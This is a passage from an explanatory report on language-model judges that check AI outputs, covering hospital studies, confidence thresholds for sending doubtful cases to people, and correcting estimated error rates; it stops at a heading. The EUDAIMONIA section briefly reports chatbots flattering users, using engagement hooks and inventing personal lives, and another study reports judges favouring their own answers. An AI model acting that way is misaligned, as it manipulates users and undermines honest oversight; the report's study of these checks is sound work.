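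On the pairs of discharge summaries, the same judge changed the winner 41.7% of the time. The clinicians preferred the human-written version in 84.6% of comparisons and the AI version in 7.4%. The judge preferred the AI version in 33.7% and never declared a tie. With only 35 pairs, the confidence interval for changed winners is 27% to 58%, but the preference for AI-written text appeared in all six models. Qwen3-235B wrote the AI summaries, yet some of the other judges preferred them even more strongly than it did, so the judges may be responding to a style that language models share.

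The letters are the closest match to the reviewer's decision. The best judge, Qwen3-235B with detailed rules, caught 90% of the sections with a major or critical error. The worst, a 27-billion-parameter model with extra medical training, caught 13%. A version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering caught only 62% with the same rules. A team that chose its judge by reputation, medical training or reasoning ability could easily have picked one that missed at least a third of the sections with serious errors.

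### Why the best judge had the worst agreement

The judge with the highest error recall on the letters also had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with the clinicians. Its Gwet's AC1 was 0.517, compared with a median of about 0.84 across all combinations of model and prompt. Pakull and colleagues attributed the low agreement to false alarms.

The article doesn't report the false alarm rate, but it can be estimated from the other figures. The confidence interval for the miss rate, 5% to 18%, is consistent with about 90 of the 710 sections being faulty. In that case, the judge would have caught about 81 of them, and an AC1 of 0.517 would imply about 200 false alarms, or nearly a third of the sound sections. That share barely changes if 70 or 110 sections were faulty instead.

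Under the same assumption, a judge that passed all 710 sections would catch no errors but have an AC1 of about 0.86, higher than the median of the real judges. A hospital that chose its judge by AC1 would have rejected the one that caught nine in ten serious errors, possibly in favour of one that caught very few.

The low agreement still affects the workload. Clinicians who read only the flagged sections would have had to read about 280, or 40% of all sections. That may be a reasonable amount of reading to catch most of the serious errors in letters to cancer patients, but it saves much less time than the Mayo judge did.

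### Why similar miss rates led to different conclusions

| | Mayo Clinic | Essen, letters only |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B with detailed rules |
| What counted as an error | Any faulty handling of a question | A major or critical error |
| Whose verdict was the standard | Consensus of two or three physicians | Either of two oncologists |
| Errors missed | 9.8% | 10.2% |
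| Sound outputs flagged | 5.4% | About a third (estimate) |
| Outputs left for people to read | 29% | About 40% (estimate) |
| Error rate among passed outputs | 3.8% | About 2% (estimate) |

The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they considered different roles for the judge. Pakull and colleagues asked what would happen if a judge replaced the experts, but they accept that one could serve as a first filter, with clinicians reading what it flags. Collaco and colleagues propose much the same arrangement and also reject replacing physicians. Neither team supports leaving all the outputs that the judge passes unread with no further checks.

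The Essen figure is more troubling because each miss is a major or critical error in a letter to a cancer patient, while many of the Mayo misses may have been incomplete answers. The Essen standard was also strict, since a section counted as faulty if even one oncologist marked it. The estimated error rate among passed sections is lower at Essen only because errors were rarer there.

The Essen miss rate is probably also too optimistic. It comes from the best of 19 combinations of model and prompt, and the researchers measured it on the same sections they used to choose that combination. Collaco and colleagues fixed their prompt before using it on the real exchanges, so their figure is a better guide to future performance on the same kind of question.

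The tasks differed in ways that would favour the Mayo judge. Its questions had a defined scope, approved guidance covered many of them, and its rubric broke the decision into steps. The Essen judge had to find any serious error in a passage about cancer treatment, apparently with less to check it against. These differences may explain much of the gap in false alarms, although nobody has run either judge on the other hospital's material.

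Language is harder to assess. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI judge can agree with physicians on German answers almost as closely as they agree with each other. Its benchmark, MedQADE, has five AI answers to each of 3,800 medical exam questions, and ten physicians assessed the answers. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' majority verdict with a kappa of 0.694, compared with 0.709 for a typical physician measured against the other nine. But each answer was only a word or a short phrase, and the judge was given the exam's own answer as guidance, so this was a much easier task than checking a letter.

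A judge that works in one language may fail in another. *HealMed* (2026) compared a judge's scores with those of medical experts on 45 answers per language. The concordance coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical, was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and 0.11 in Japanese. In Japanese, more than a third of the judge's scores differed from the experts' by more than one point on a five-point scale, so the low coefficient reflects real disagreement.

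Error recall ranged from 13% to 90% across models on the same letters, so the choice of model matters. Both hospitals used models from 2025, and current ones might do better. A newer model would still need its own test, because neither study shows which kinds of error an upgrade would fix.

### Scores that agree in rank but not in level

Earlier research on clinical summaries looked more encouraging than the Essen results. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of judges in healthcare, describes a 2025 study by Croxford and colleagues that used a rubric with nine criteria to score summaries of patients' records. Scores from o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the clinicians' scores and a median difference of zero. The model took 22 seconds per summary, while physicians took about ten minutes.

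Pakull and colleagues used an adapted version of the same rubric. Pooled over all criteria, their judges' agreement with the clinicians was 0.62–0.87 on the report summaries, a range that includes Croxford and colleagues' figure. The two statistics aren't identical, but the comparison shows that a judge can have a good pooled figure and still make large errors on single criteria. The median difference can also be zero despite such errors, because scores that are too high on one criterion can offset scores that are too low on another.

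If a judge is consistently too generous or too strict, its owners can try to correct its scores. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* with a jury of three models, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The jury scored diagnoses for 300 patients in South African public hospitals. It compared each output with the diagnosis and reasoning of a panel of two specialists, so it wasn't reference-free.

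On a five-point scale, the jury's scores were 0.9 to 1.3 points lower than the specialists', depending on the criterion. The researchers corrected the jury's scores with isotonic regression, which they fitted on 330 diagnoses that the specialists had scored. This method estimates the score the specialists would have given for each jury score, while ensuring that a higher jury score never leads to a lower corrected one. The correction eliminated the average difference.

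After the correction, individual scores still had a typical error (root mean square) of 1.0 to 1.3 points. That is small enough for comparing AI systems over many cases, where errors partly cancel out, but too large for deciding whether one patient's diagnosis is safe. The jury's ranking of eight diagnosing agents (seven AI models and the hospital's own doctors, or eight models) was close to the specialists' ranking.

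The jury seemed good at recognising dangerous diagnoses. Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe error when the specialists considered a diagnosis risky for the patient but another assessor scored its safety at least three points higher than they did. The jury made this error on 4.2% of the risky diagnoses, and a second set of human panels with the same information made it on 16.7%. The human figure appears to come from only two errors in 12 diagnoses, so it is weak evidence that the jury is safer than people.

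One of the jury's severe errors involved a stroke in a young patient. The specialists considered the diagnosis risky because younger stroke patients need different care. The jury didn't have the patient's age, and nothing in the reference diagnosis made up for that.

The researchers also used the jury to find mistakes by the hospitals' own doctors. The jury compared AI diagnoses with the ward's, and many of the cases with the worst safety scores went to the specialists. The specialists disagreed with the ward more often when the score was lower. This is a sound use of an imperfect judge, since a false alarm leads to one unnecessary review and the specialists make the final decision.

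### Judges that almost never decline to rule

The physicians in MedQADE could abstain if they lacked the expertise to assess an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The nine AI judges had the same option and the same instructions, but seven abstained on at most 0.51% of answers. The two judges that agreed best with the physicians never abstained.

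The refund judge may hardly ever answer "cannot assess", even though its specification includes that option, so the shop can't assume that difficult replies will reach a person that way. The two weakest judges in MedQADE abstained most often, so an abstention isn't necessarily a sign of good judgment either. Philipp and colleagues point out that counting abstentions can't show whether they fall on the answers a judge would have got wrong. To test the refund judge, the shop could remove the order record from some of its cases and check whether the judge then answers "cannot assess".

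MedQADE gives more evidence that judges favour their own answers. Four of the five judges that assessed themselves accepted their own answers more often than judges from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth accepted its own less often. Rouillard and colleagues found no such bias in their jury, perhaps because the specialists' diagnosis gave it a firmer standard than MedQADE's exam answers, which the judges were told to use only for orientation.

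### How far the medical evidence reaches

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. In many of the studies that checked, AI judges had moderate to strong agreement with experts, but agreement varied widely between tasks. The field is very young, with seven of the studies dating from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

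Much of this research provides little evidence on whether a hospital could stop reading outputs. The most common judge was GPT-4o, which is now old. Only six studies had the judge retrieve outside evidence such as guidelines or patient records, although others may have put source material directly in the prompt. Of the 54 studies on clinical decisions, 19 concerned diagnosis and screening, eight treatment, and five safety and quality, so there is less evidence about the decisions where a missed error could do the most direct harm.

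### Judging how a chatbot treats people

Outside medicine, *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to measure whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment. Claude Opus 4.6 judged replies from 26 models against a rubric covering behaviour such as flattering the user, inventing a personal life or failing to disclose being an AI. The judge had no reference answer, since many different replies to a lonely user could be acceptable.

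Six people from the research group checked 90 of the replies. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), nearly as often as they agreed with each other (88.9%, kappa 0.76). They weren't psychologists, so the result doesn't show how an expert in unhealthy attachment would have judged the replies.

The researchers then ran a second check with 20 replies for each of the nine requirements. Overall kappa was 0.65 between the judge and people, and 0.73 between people. Results for individual requirements varied much more.

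| Requirement | Two people agreed | Judge and people agreed |
|---|---|---|
| No invented personal life | 95% | 97.5% |
| No expression of emotions | 85% | 92.5% |
| No engagement hooks (tactics to prolong the chat) | 95% | 82.5% |
| No deference to false or questionable claims | 80% | 70% |
| No flattery | 90% | 70% |

Each row covers 20 replies, so small differences mean little. The gap on flattery is large enough to take seriously, especially since two other judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people on only 65% of those replies. A judge can recognise an invented childhood just by finding the claim, but to recognise flattery it has to decide how much praise the user's message deserved. The people seem to have shared a sense of this that the judges lacked.

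The three judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.96, but their estimates of how often the chatbots broke the rules differed. GPT-5.4 flagged 79% of replies for engagement hooks, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer could use any of the three to see which model behaves better overall, but would have to find out which judge is accurate on a particular rule before claiming that a model breaks it in fewer than 10% of replies.

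### Which judgments come closest to the experts'

The same differences between criteria appear in medicine. Genovese and colleagues describe a study by Diekmann and colleagues in which five open-weight judges assessed 1,080 answers to patients' questions. Three experts had labelled each answer on eight criteria. The table shows the judges' average accuracy.

| What the judges assessed | Average accuracy |
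|---|---|
| Grammar | 99% |
| Agreement with the scientific consensus | 98% |
| Bias | 97% |
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | 95% |
| Likelihood of harm | 79% |
| Extent of possible harm | 70% |
| Missing content | 68% |
| Empathy | 49% |

The highest figures may overstate the judges' ability, because serious problems were rare and a judge could have scored well by accepting nearly everything. Diekmann and colleagues therefore also wrote 35 plausible answers that contradicted the medical consensus. The judges' only failure was on a subtle error about how a rare disease spreads. This result is better evidence that they could recognise false medical statements, at least on topics well covered in public sources.

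Judges also do well when they can compare a statement with a record. VeriFact, another system in the same review, breaks an account of a hospital stay into separate statements and looks up the relevant facts in the patient's record. It agreed with the clinicians' settled labels on about 93% of sentences, while the clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5% of statements. The two figures are based on different standards, so they don't prove that VeriFact is better than a clinician. VeriFact also tended to mark doctors' statements as unsupported, because doctors sometimes mention things they know but never entered in the record.

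Judges had trouble with omissions in several of these studies. Missing content was one of the weakest criteria in Diekmann and colleagues' test, and incomplete or unspecific answers accounted for half of the false alarms at the Mayo Clinic. At Essen, the judge scored thoroughness too low on both sets of summaries. One likely reason is that a judge can check a false statement that appears in the text, but identifying an omission requires knowing what the reader needed, which clinicians learn from experience and rubrics seldom spell out.

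Judgments of harm and tone are even less reliable, because they depend on how a particular person would react. The Essen judges agreed least with the clinicians when choosing the better of two long texts, a task that combines all of these difficulties.

By these standards, the refund judge has one of the easier tasks. Its policy is short, it has access to the order record, and most serious errors are false promises or wrongful refusals that it can check against a rule. The shop should expect more disagreement over replies that are accurate but incomplete, such as one that correctly offers store credit without mentioning that it expires. Its specialists should decide in advance which omissions count as errors and list them in the rubric, and the shop should measure them as a separate category.

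## Deciding which outputs still go to a person

The workload calculation for the Mayo Clinic assumed that physicians would read every answer the judge flagged and none that it passed. That treats all passes alike, although the judge's confidence may range from near certainty to little better than a guess. In selective judging, the judge gives a verdict and a confidence level, and the verdict stands only if the confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger judge or to a person.

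Suppose the refund judge passes one reply with a confidence of 0.98 and another with 0.71. If the threshold is 0.9, the shop sends the first reply to the customer and a specialist reads the second. A higher threshold makes the released replies safer but lowers coverage, the share of replies that the judge decides alone.

In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) measured this trade-off on pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. The table shows two judges' coverage at each limit on how often their accepted verdicts may differ from people's.

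| Limit on disagreement | Coverage, Llama-3.1-70B | Coverage, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 2% |
| 10% | 54% | 25% |
| 15% | 79% | 56% |
| 20% | 95% | 80% |
| 25% | 100% | 99% |

Without any threshold, Llama disagreed with people on 24.5% of the pairs, so it can keep every verdict under a 25% limit. Tightening the limit from 10% to 5% removes nearly all of the coverage. On RewardBench, an easier collection where Llama disagreed on only 13.4% of pairs, it kept 94% of its verdicts at the 10% limit. A threshold can identify verdicts that are safe to accept, but there will be few of them if the judge is often wrong.

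### Setting the threshold

Trying thresholds on some human-labelled cases and keeping the lowest one with an acceptable error rate tends to pick a threshold whose low error rate there is due to chance. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a method that accounts for this. The method was designed for choices between two texts, but its steps also work for pass-or-fail verdicts.

1. Draw a random calibration set and have people label it. Decide in advance how much disagreement is tolerable (say 5%) and how confident the result should be (say 90%).
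2. Run the judge on the same cases and record its verdict and confidence on each.
3. Take a very strict threshold. Count the cases that reach it, *n*, and the disagreements with people among them, *k*.
4. Calculate the highest true disagreement rate that is still compatible with so few disagreements. This is the largest *R* for which *n* cases would produce *k* or fewer disagreements with a probability of at least 10%.
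5. If *R* is within the tolerable limit, lower the threshold a little and repeat. At the first failure, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

The shop might get these results from 500 labelled replies.

| Threshold | Replies accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 120 | 1 | 0.8% | 3.2% | Yes |
| 0.95 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.0% | Yes |
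| 0.90 | 280 | 8 | 2.9% | 4.6% | Yes |
| 0.85 | 340 | 13 | 3.8% | 5.5% | No |

The shop would choose 0.90, which gives a coverage of 56%. Someone looking only at the observed rate would have gone down to 0.85 or lower. Each threshold has to pass before the next is tested, because a team that tested every threshold and picked its favourite would have many chances to pass by luck.

With no disagreements, the bound *R* for *n* accepted cases comes from (1 − *R*)ⁿ = 0.10. Supporting a 5% limit with 90% confidence therefore takes at least 45 accepted cases, and a 1% limit takes at least 230. With one disagreement, these minimums rise to 77 and 388.

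If the shop applied the method directly to the refund judge, a 5% limit would show almost nothing about whether the judge catches errors. Judge A passed all 1,000 replies and still disagreed with people on only 5% of them. The shop should send every flagged reply to a specialist, apply the method only to the passed ones, and set a limit well below 5%. It should also label far more than the minimum, because even if only 0.5% of the confident passes are faulty, a sample of 230 will contain at least one faulty reply about two times in three, and the 1% limit will then fail.

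### The results of *Trust or Escalate*

Jung and colleagues tested the method with a cascade of judges. Mistral-7B, a small model, judged every case first. If its confidence was too low, the case went to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5's confidence was also too low. If GPT-4's confidence was too low as well, the case got no automatic verdict. They aimed for 90% agreement with people on pairs of summaries and repeated the experiment 1,000 times, each time with a different random split into 500 calibration cases and a test set.

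| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, accepted at a confidence of 0.9 or more | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold set by the observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade, threshold set by the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

These judges are old, and a current model would cover more, but the comparison between the last two rows is less dated. Using the upper bound reduced coverage by two points and nearly doubled the chance of meeting the target, to about the 90% the researchers had asked for.

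On chatbot answers, people agreed with each other 81.5% of the time on the cases the cascade declined to judge and 90.2% on the cases it accepted. This is reassuring about the judges' confidence, but it means that reviewers get the cases on which one person's verdict is least reliable. When a mistake would be expensive, a second reviewer may be worth the money.

### Why the judges were too confident

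You can easily get a confidence from a language model by reading the probability it assigns to the word that gives its verdict, or by asking it for a number. Jung and colleagues found that both methods gave confidence that was far too high. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators 72% of the time, and its confidence was off by about 22 percentage points on average with either method. GPT-4 was roughly as accurate as a single annotator, but its confidence didn't reflect how often annotators disagree with each other.

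Their remedy, simulated annotators, runs the judge five times on each case. Each prompt contains five examples of one real annotator's choices, and the method averages the resulting probabilities. Confidence falls if the five simulated annotators disagree. The average gap shrank from 22 points to under 10 on AlpacaEval and from 20 to 4 on the summaries.

The name may be an overstatement, though. When the researchers gave the examples random labels, the gap still shrank to 11 points on AlpacaEval and 8 on the summaries. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging over varied prompts, and less from imitating real annotators.

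Newer models still have this problem. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna had to choose the correct legal holding from a list or say that none was correct. When the list didn't include the correct holding, the model picked a wrong one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that newer models are not always better calibrated, and that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best calibrated, consistently understated its confidence.

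A threshold set on labelled cases can work even if the judge's confidence is too high or too low, as long as verdicts with lower confidence are wrong more often. If a judge reports 0.99 for verdicts that are right 90% of the time and 0.95 for verdicts that are right 70% of the time, the shop can still separate the two groups. No threshold helps if the judge's confidence is unrelated to whether its verdicts are right.

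### Successors

*SCOPE* improves the confidence measure for choices between two answers. It runs the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and averages the two probabilities. A judge that always picks the first answer then scores near 0.5, which counts as unsure. On MT-Bench, the AUC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones was 0.78 with Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 0.60 for simulated annotators, and the method took two calls instead of five. The method needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

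SCOPE also replaces the binomial bound with a conformal one. Conformal methods assume that calibration cases and future cases come in no particular order, so that the next case could equally well have been one of the calibration cases. The rule here is simple. A threshold is acceptable if

(*k* + 1) / *n* ≤ the limit.

With no disagreements, 20 accepted cases are enough for SCOPE to set a 5% limit and 100 for a 1% limit, less than half of what Jung and colleagues' method needs. But SCOPE's guarantee is weaker. Jung and colleagues' limit holds with 90% confidence for the calibration set a team actually has, while SCOPE's holds on average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. With a 10% limit, SCOPE's average disagreement was 9.7–9.9%, so many individual runs were probably above 10%. A shop that calibrates once and then releases thousands of replies would do better with the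 stricter guarantee.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), by the same three researchers, turns to right-or-wrong verdicts, which are closer to the shop's problem. A judge without a reference answer first rules on a factual answer from its own knowledge. If it is unsure, it searches the web and rules again, and if it is still unsure, the case is meant to go to a person. Two thresholds, set jointly using a binomial bound, control the two stages. On one set of questions with a 20% error limit, the search raised the coverage of Qwen3-8B from 7% to 82%.

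At a 5% limit, none of the four judges covered more than 21% of the answers on any of the four question sets. They were small models, and a stronger judge would surely cover more. The error rates are also less certain than they look, because the "true" labels came from another language model that compared the answers with references. In addition, the main calibration searches many pairs of thresholds for the best coverage, without the fixed order that protects Jung and colleagues' method. The researchers also report a version with a correction.

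Some similar-sounding guarantees are weaker because they limit the share of wrong verdicts among all cases rather than among accepted ones. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) combines several judges and sets this kind of limit, counting a case handed to a person as no error. If such a system has a limit of 10% and accepts 40% of cases, up to a quarter of the accepted verdicts can be wrong (10/40). Anyone who wants to leave outputs unread should check that the limit applies to the accepted ones.

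All these methods work well only if the judge is less confident where it makes more errors. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* that this pattern breaks down when a judge has to pick the best of 10 or 20 answers. They largely restore it by having the judge draw up a shortlist first and choose from that. The refund judge sees one reply at a time, so it doesn't have this problem.

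### A test on current models

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on models from this year. JEV is a commercial judge that returns only a probability for each possible verdict, with no explanation. It costs about $0.04 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12 for GPT-6 Astra. JEV judged first, and cases where its verdict was uncertain went to GPT-6.

On 1,610 held-out pairs of answers, JEV passed 31% to GPT-6. Together they were 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. In a live test on two new and harder sets, where JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6, it passed on 74% of the pairs. The combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly but saved only a quarter of the cost. People in GPT-6's place would have had to read about a third of the pairs in the first test and three-quarters in the second.

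The researchers also found that, with about 100 labelled cases, a threshold based on the observed accuracy had a 45% risk of losing more than two points to GPT-6. A more cautious threshold, based on a confidence bound, had a risk of about 5%.

A more accurate judge doesn't always assign lower confidence to its mistakes. On RewardBench, GPT-6 assigned a confidence of at least 0.9 to 41% of its mistakes, while JEV did so for 21% of its own. A team should therefore check how many errors lie above the confidence threshold as well as overall accuracy.

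The most worrying result comes from 200 general chatbot responses that the judges had to check for made-up content without a reference or source. JEV agreed with the human labels on 53.5% and GPT-5.4 on 56%, barely better than chance, yet their average confidence was 0.91 and 0.96. JEV's confidence was useless for finding its errors (AUC 0.498). The labels are old and may contain mistakes, but the result shows how selective judging can fail when the judge lacks the evidence. The judge decides nearly every case itself instead of passing it to a person, and gets nearly half of them wrong. Agreement was about 70% on summaries that the judges could compare with the source document.

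### What the guarantee leaves out

A 5% error limit applies to the accepted cases as a whole. Suppose the refund judge accepts 1,000 replies, of which 100 concern sale items. If 40 of those and 10 of the other 900 are wrong, the overall error rate is 5%, which meets the limit, but 40% of the accepted replies about sale items are wrong. The shop can guard against this by calibrating the judge separately for important categories.

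The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested one way this assumption can fail by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The results still met the target in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage. That is encouraging for a shop that switches to a new AI model, but the users' questions stayed much the same in this test, and a new returns policy could be a much bigger change.

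Moving to another task is even riskier. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) took formulas that correct a judge's confidence on one task and applied them to another, using judges that also saw a reference answer. Platt scaling, a common type of formula, made the confidence worse in 34% of the transfers between tasks. A simple correction fitted on just 16 labelled cases from the new task made it worse in 9%. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern. Sixteen labels can be enough to correct a confidence scale, but they can't support a strict limit on the disagreement rate, because even 16 cases without a disagreement leave an upper bound of 13% on that rate.

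The limit also applies only to agreement, so it misses any mistakes the judge shares with the specialists. It counts all disagreements equally, whether the reply misstates a posting date or promises £800 that the shop doesn't owe.

### Adding the cost of a mistake

Because some mistakes cost more than others, the shop can set a separate limit for each level of severity. If a review costs *r* and would catch any mistake, and an undetected mistake costs *C*, releasing a reply unread is cheaper when its probability of being wrong is below *r*/*C*. The table assumes that a review costs £2, and its last column gives the fewest passed calibration replies, all of them sound, that could support each limit with 90% confidence.

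| Type of reply | Cost of a mistake | Highest acceptable risk | Calibration replies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to pack and post a return | £10 | 20% | 11 |
| Promise of a refund of about £80 | £80 | 2.5% | 91 |
| Refusal that could lead to a legal claim | £400 | 0.5% | 460 |

The shop then runs the threshold procedure within each type. Refund promises may need a higher confidence than postage advice to go out unchecked. If the shop can't find 460 confident passes among refusals of the last type, specialists should read all of those refusals. Code can assign most replies to a type from the order value and the action promised, which is safer than having the judge rate how serious its own mistake would be.

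The real limits need to be stricter for two reasons. First, the rule *r*/*C* applies to each reply, but the guarantee covers only an average, and replies just above the threshold are riskier than that average. Second, with three separate limits at 90% confidence, there could be up to a 30% chance that at least one fails. To keep the overall chance at 10%, the shop needs about 97% confidence for each limit, which raises the 460 to 679.

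### Anterior's review queue

The insurance-authorisation system that Lovejoy describes follows this pattern on a large scale, though without a published guarantee. Anterior's software either approves a treatment request or sends it for clinical review. The evaluator grades confidence in that result, from high confidence that it is right to a prediction that it is wrong. A language-model judge, a set of logical rules or both can produce the grade.

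For a result too doubtful to go straight to the insurer, Anterior has three routes:

- another AI pipeline processes the case again, possibly with more expensive models
- an on-call clinician at Anterior reviews it before the result goes out
- the insurer's own staff see it in their dashboard and decide.

The choice matters because insurers expect an answer within an agreed time. A second pipeline can return an answer at any hour, but it may miss the same things as the first. The third route moves the work to the customer, so it saves more work for Anterior's clinicians than for the health system as a whole.

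Anterior orders its review queue by combining the confidence grades with the cost of the procedure, the risk of bias and past error rates. Lovejoy gives no formula, but multiplying the chance of error by the cost shows why cost matters. A queue ordered by confidence alone would put a $500 scan with a 30% chance of error ahead of a $20,000 operation with a 4% chance, even though the scan puts $150 at stake and the operation $800.

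A ranked queue suits a team with fixed staff, because clinicians can start at the top and stop when the day ends. But it doesn't limit the errors in the cases they don't reach. If the ranking uses past error rates that come only from reviewed cases, a type of case that never gets near the top will keep its low recorded error rate, even if its true rate is high. This is one reason to also check a random sample of passed outputs.

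Lovejoy reports that the AI agreed with human reviewers 94% of the time and that human reviewers agreed with each other 95% of the time, but doesn't describe the sample or the method in the talk. Percentages of agreement also don't show how many errors Anterior's evaluator catches. An excellent evaluator could produce these figures, and Anterior's willingness to rely on the evaluator when releasing results suggests that the company has better evidence than it showed.

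### Letting uncertainty choose the human checks

A human verdict on one doubtful case can also be evidence about similar cases. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) uses this to correct a judge that chooses between two answers. The method starts with a few choices that people have checked and trains a small model to estimate how likely each of the judge's other choices is to match the human one. It applies the evidence from checked cases to similar unchecked ones, asks people about cases that remain uncertain, and repeats these steps. At the end, it reverses the choices that it estimates are probably wrong.

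On 2,949 comparisons of answers to coding questions, GPT-5.4's choices matched people's 63.9% of the time. AURA raised this to 67.2% with about 101 human labels, while four standard machine-learning methods, each given 590 labels, made the judge's choices worse. For the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B, AURA raised agreement from 54% to 78% with about 279 labels. Even with AURA, GPT-5.4's choices still differ from people's in about a third of comparisons, so these results don't justify releasing coding answers unread.

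Choosing uncertain cases for people to check improved agreement surprisingly little compared with random selection. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, AURA raised agreement by 3.3 points when it chose the uncertain cases and by 2.8 points when it chose cases at random. Random selection did better in a version without the trained part of the model. Most of the gain came from spreading the evidence to similar cases. A team with little time to build such a system could therefore start with random checks, which also give it a direct estimate of the overall error rate.

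## Estimating the true error rate from a small human sample

The shop's managers will also want to know how many of the AI's replies are wrong overall. They can't read this directly from the share the judge flags, because the judge's false alarms and missed errors rarely cancel out.

Suppose the refund judge has an error recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and 140 of 1,500 replies are faulty. The judge catches 112 of the faulty replies and also flags 68 of the 1,360 sound ones. It therefore flags 180 replies, or 12%, when only 9.3% are faulty.

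### Working back from the flags

In practice, the shop sees the 12% and wants to find the 9.3%. Luo and Gao's equation gives the share flagged as *F* + (*R* − *F*) × *p*, where *R* is the error recall, *F* the false alarm rate and *p* the true share of faulty outputs. Subtracting *F* and dividing by *R* − *F* gives

*p* = (share flagged − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

For the refund judge, the estimated true error rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 9.3%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The estimate depends on the judge's detection rate (0.80) and false-alarm rate (0.05), which the shop knows only roughly.

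| Share flagged | Error recall | False alarm rate | Estimated true error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 80% | 5% | 9.3% |
| 12% | 60% | 5% | 12.7% |
| 12% | 80% | 8% | 5.6% |
| 12% | 80% | 12% | 0% |

Lowering the recall by 20 points changes the estimate less than raising the false alarm rate by three points. Over 90% of the replies are sound, so a small increase in how often the judge flags them adds many flags. A shop with few errors should therefore measure the false alarm rate especially carefully. If the judge flags a smaller share of replies than its supposed false alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number because of chance or a wrong rate.

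### Adding a confidence interval

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both rates as well as in the share flagged. Rewritten for error recall and the false alarm rate, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × *F*(1 − *F*)/*s* + *p*² × *R*(1 − *R*)/*e* ] / (*R* − *F*)².

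Here *f* is the share of the *n* judged outputs that the judge flagged, and *s* and *e* are the numbers of outputs that people labelled sound and faulty to measure the judge's accuracy. The full method also adjusts the counts slightly to make the interval more reliable in small samples.

Judging more outputs shrinks only the first term. If the refund judge has judged 10,000 replies and the shop has labelled 100 faulty and 100 sound ones, the 95% interval is about 9.3% plus or minus 5.3 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from estimating the false alarm rate.

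Lee and colleagues therefore divide the labels unequally. They first label a small pilot set, for example 10 faulty and 10 sound outputs, to get rough values for the two rates. They then aim for

*e*/*s* ≈ (share flagged / share passed) × √(miss rate / false alarm rate).

For the refund judge, this gives about 43 faulty and 157 sound replies, and the margin falls to 4.5 points. But finding 43 faulty replies by random sampling would take about 460 labels. The shop can't take them from the flagged replies either, because the judge caught all of those, so its recall would look perfect.

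In simulations with a judge that caught 70% of errors and wrongly flagged 10% of sound outputs, the corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, as intended. Intervals around the raw share almost never did, except at a few error rates where the judge's mistakes canceled out. Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The intervals for six models' win rates were reliable but 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

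### Is the correction worth using?

The shop could instead ignore the judge, read 200 random replies and report the share that are faulty. At an error rate of 9.3%, this estimate has a margin of error of about 4.0 points, which is smaller than the corrected estimate's.

This case isn't unusual. Lee and colleagues worked out when their method beats human review alone, assuming an unlimited supply of judged outputs. If the judge has 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, the method does better only when the system's true error rate is between about 17% and 83%. With 95% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, the range is about 6% to 94%. Many live systems have lower error rates than that.

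None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than the weaker ones. On AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

### When the correction makes things worse

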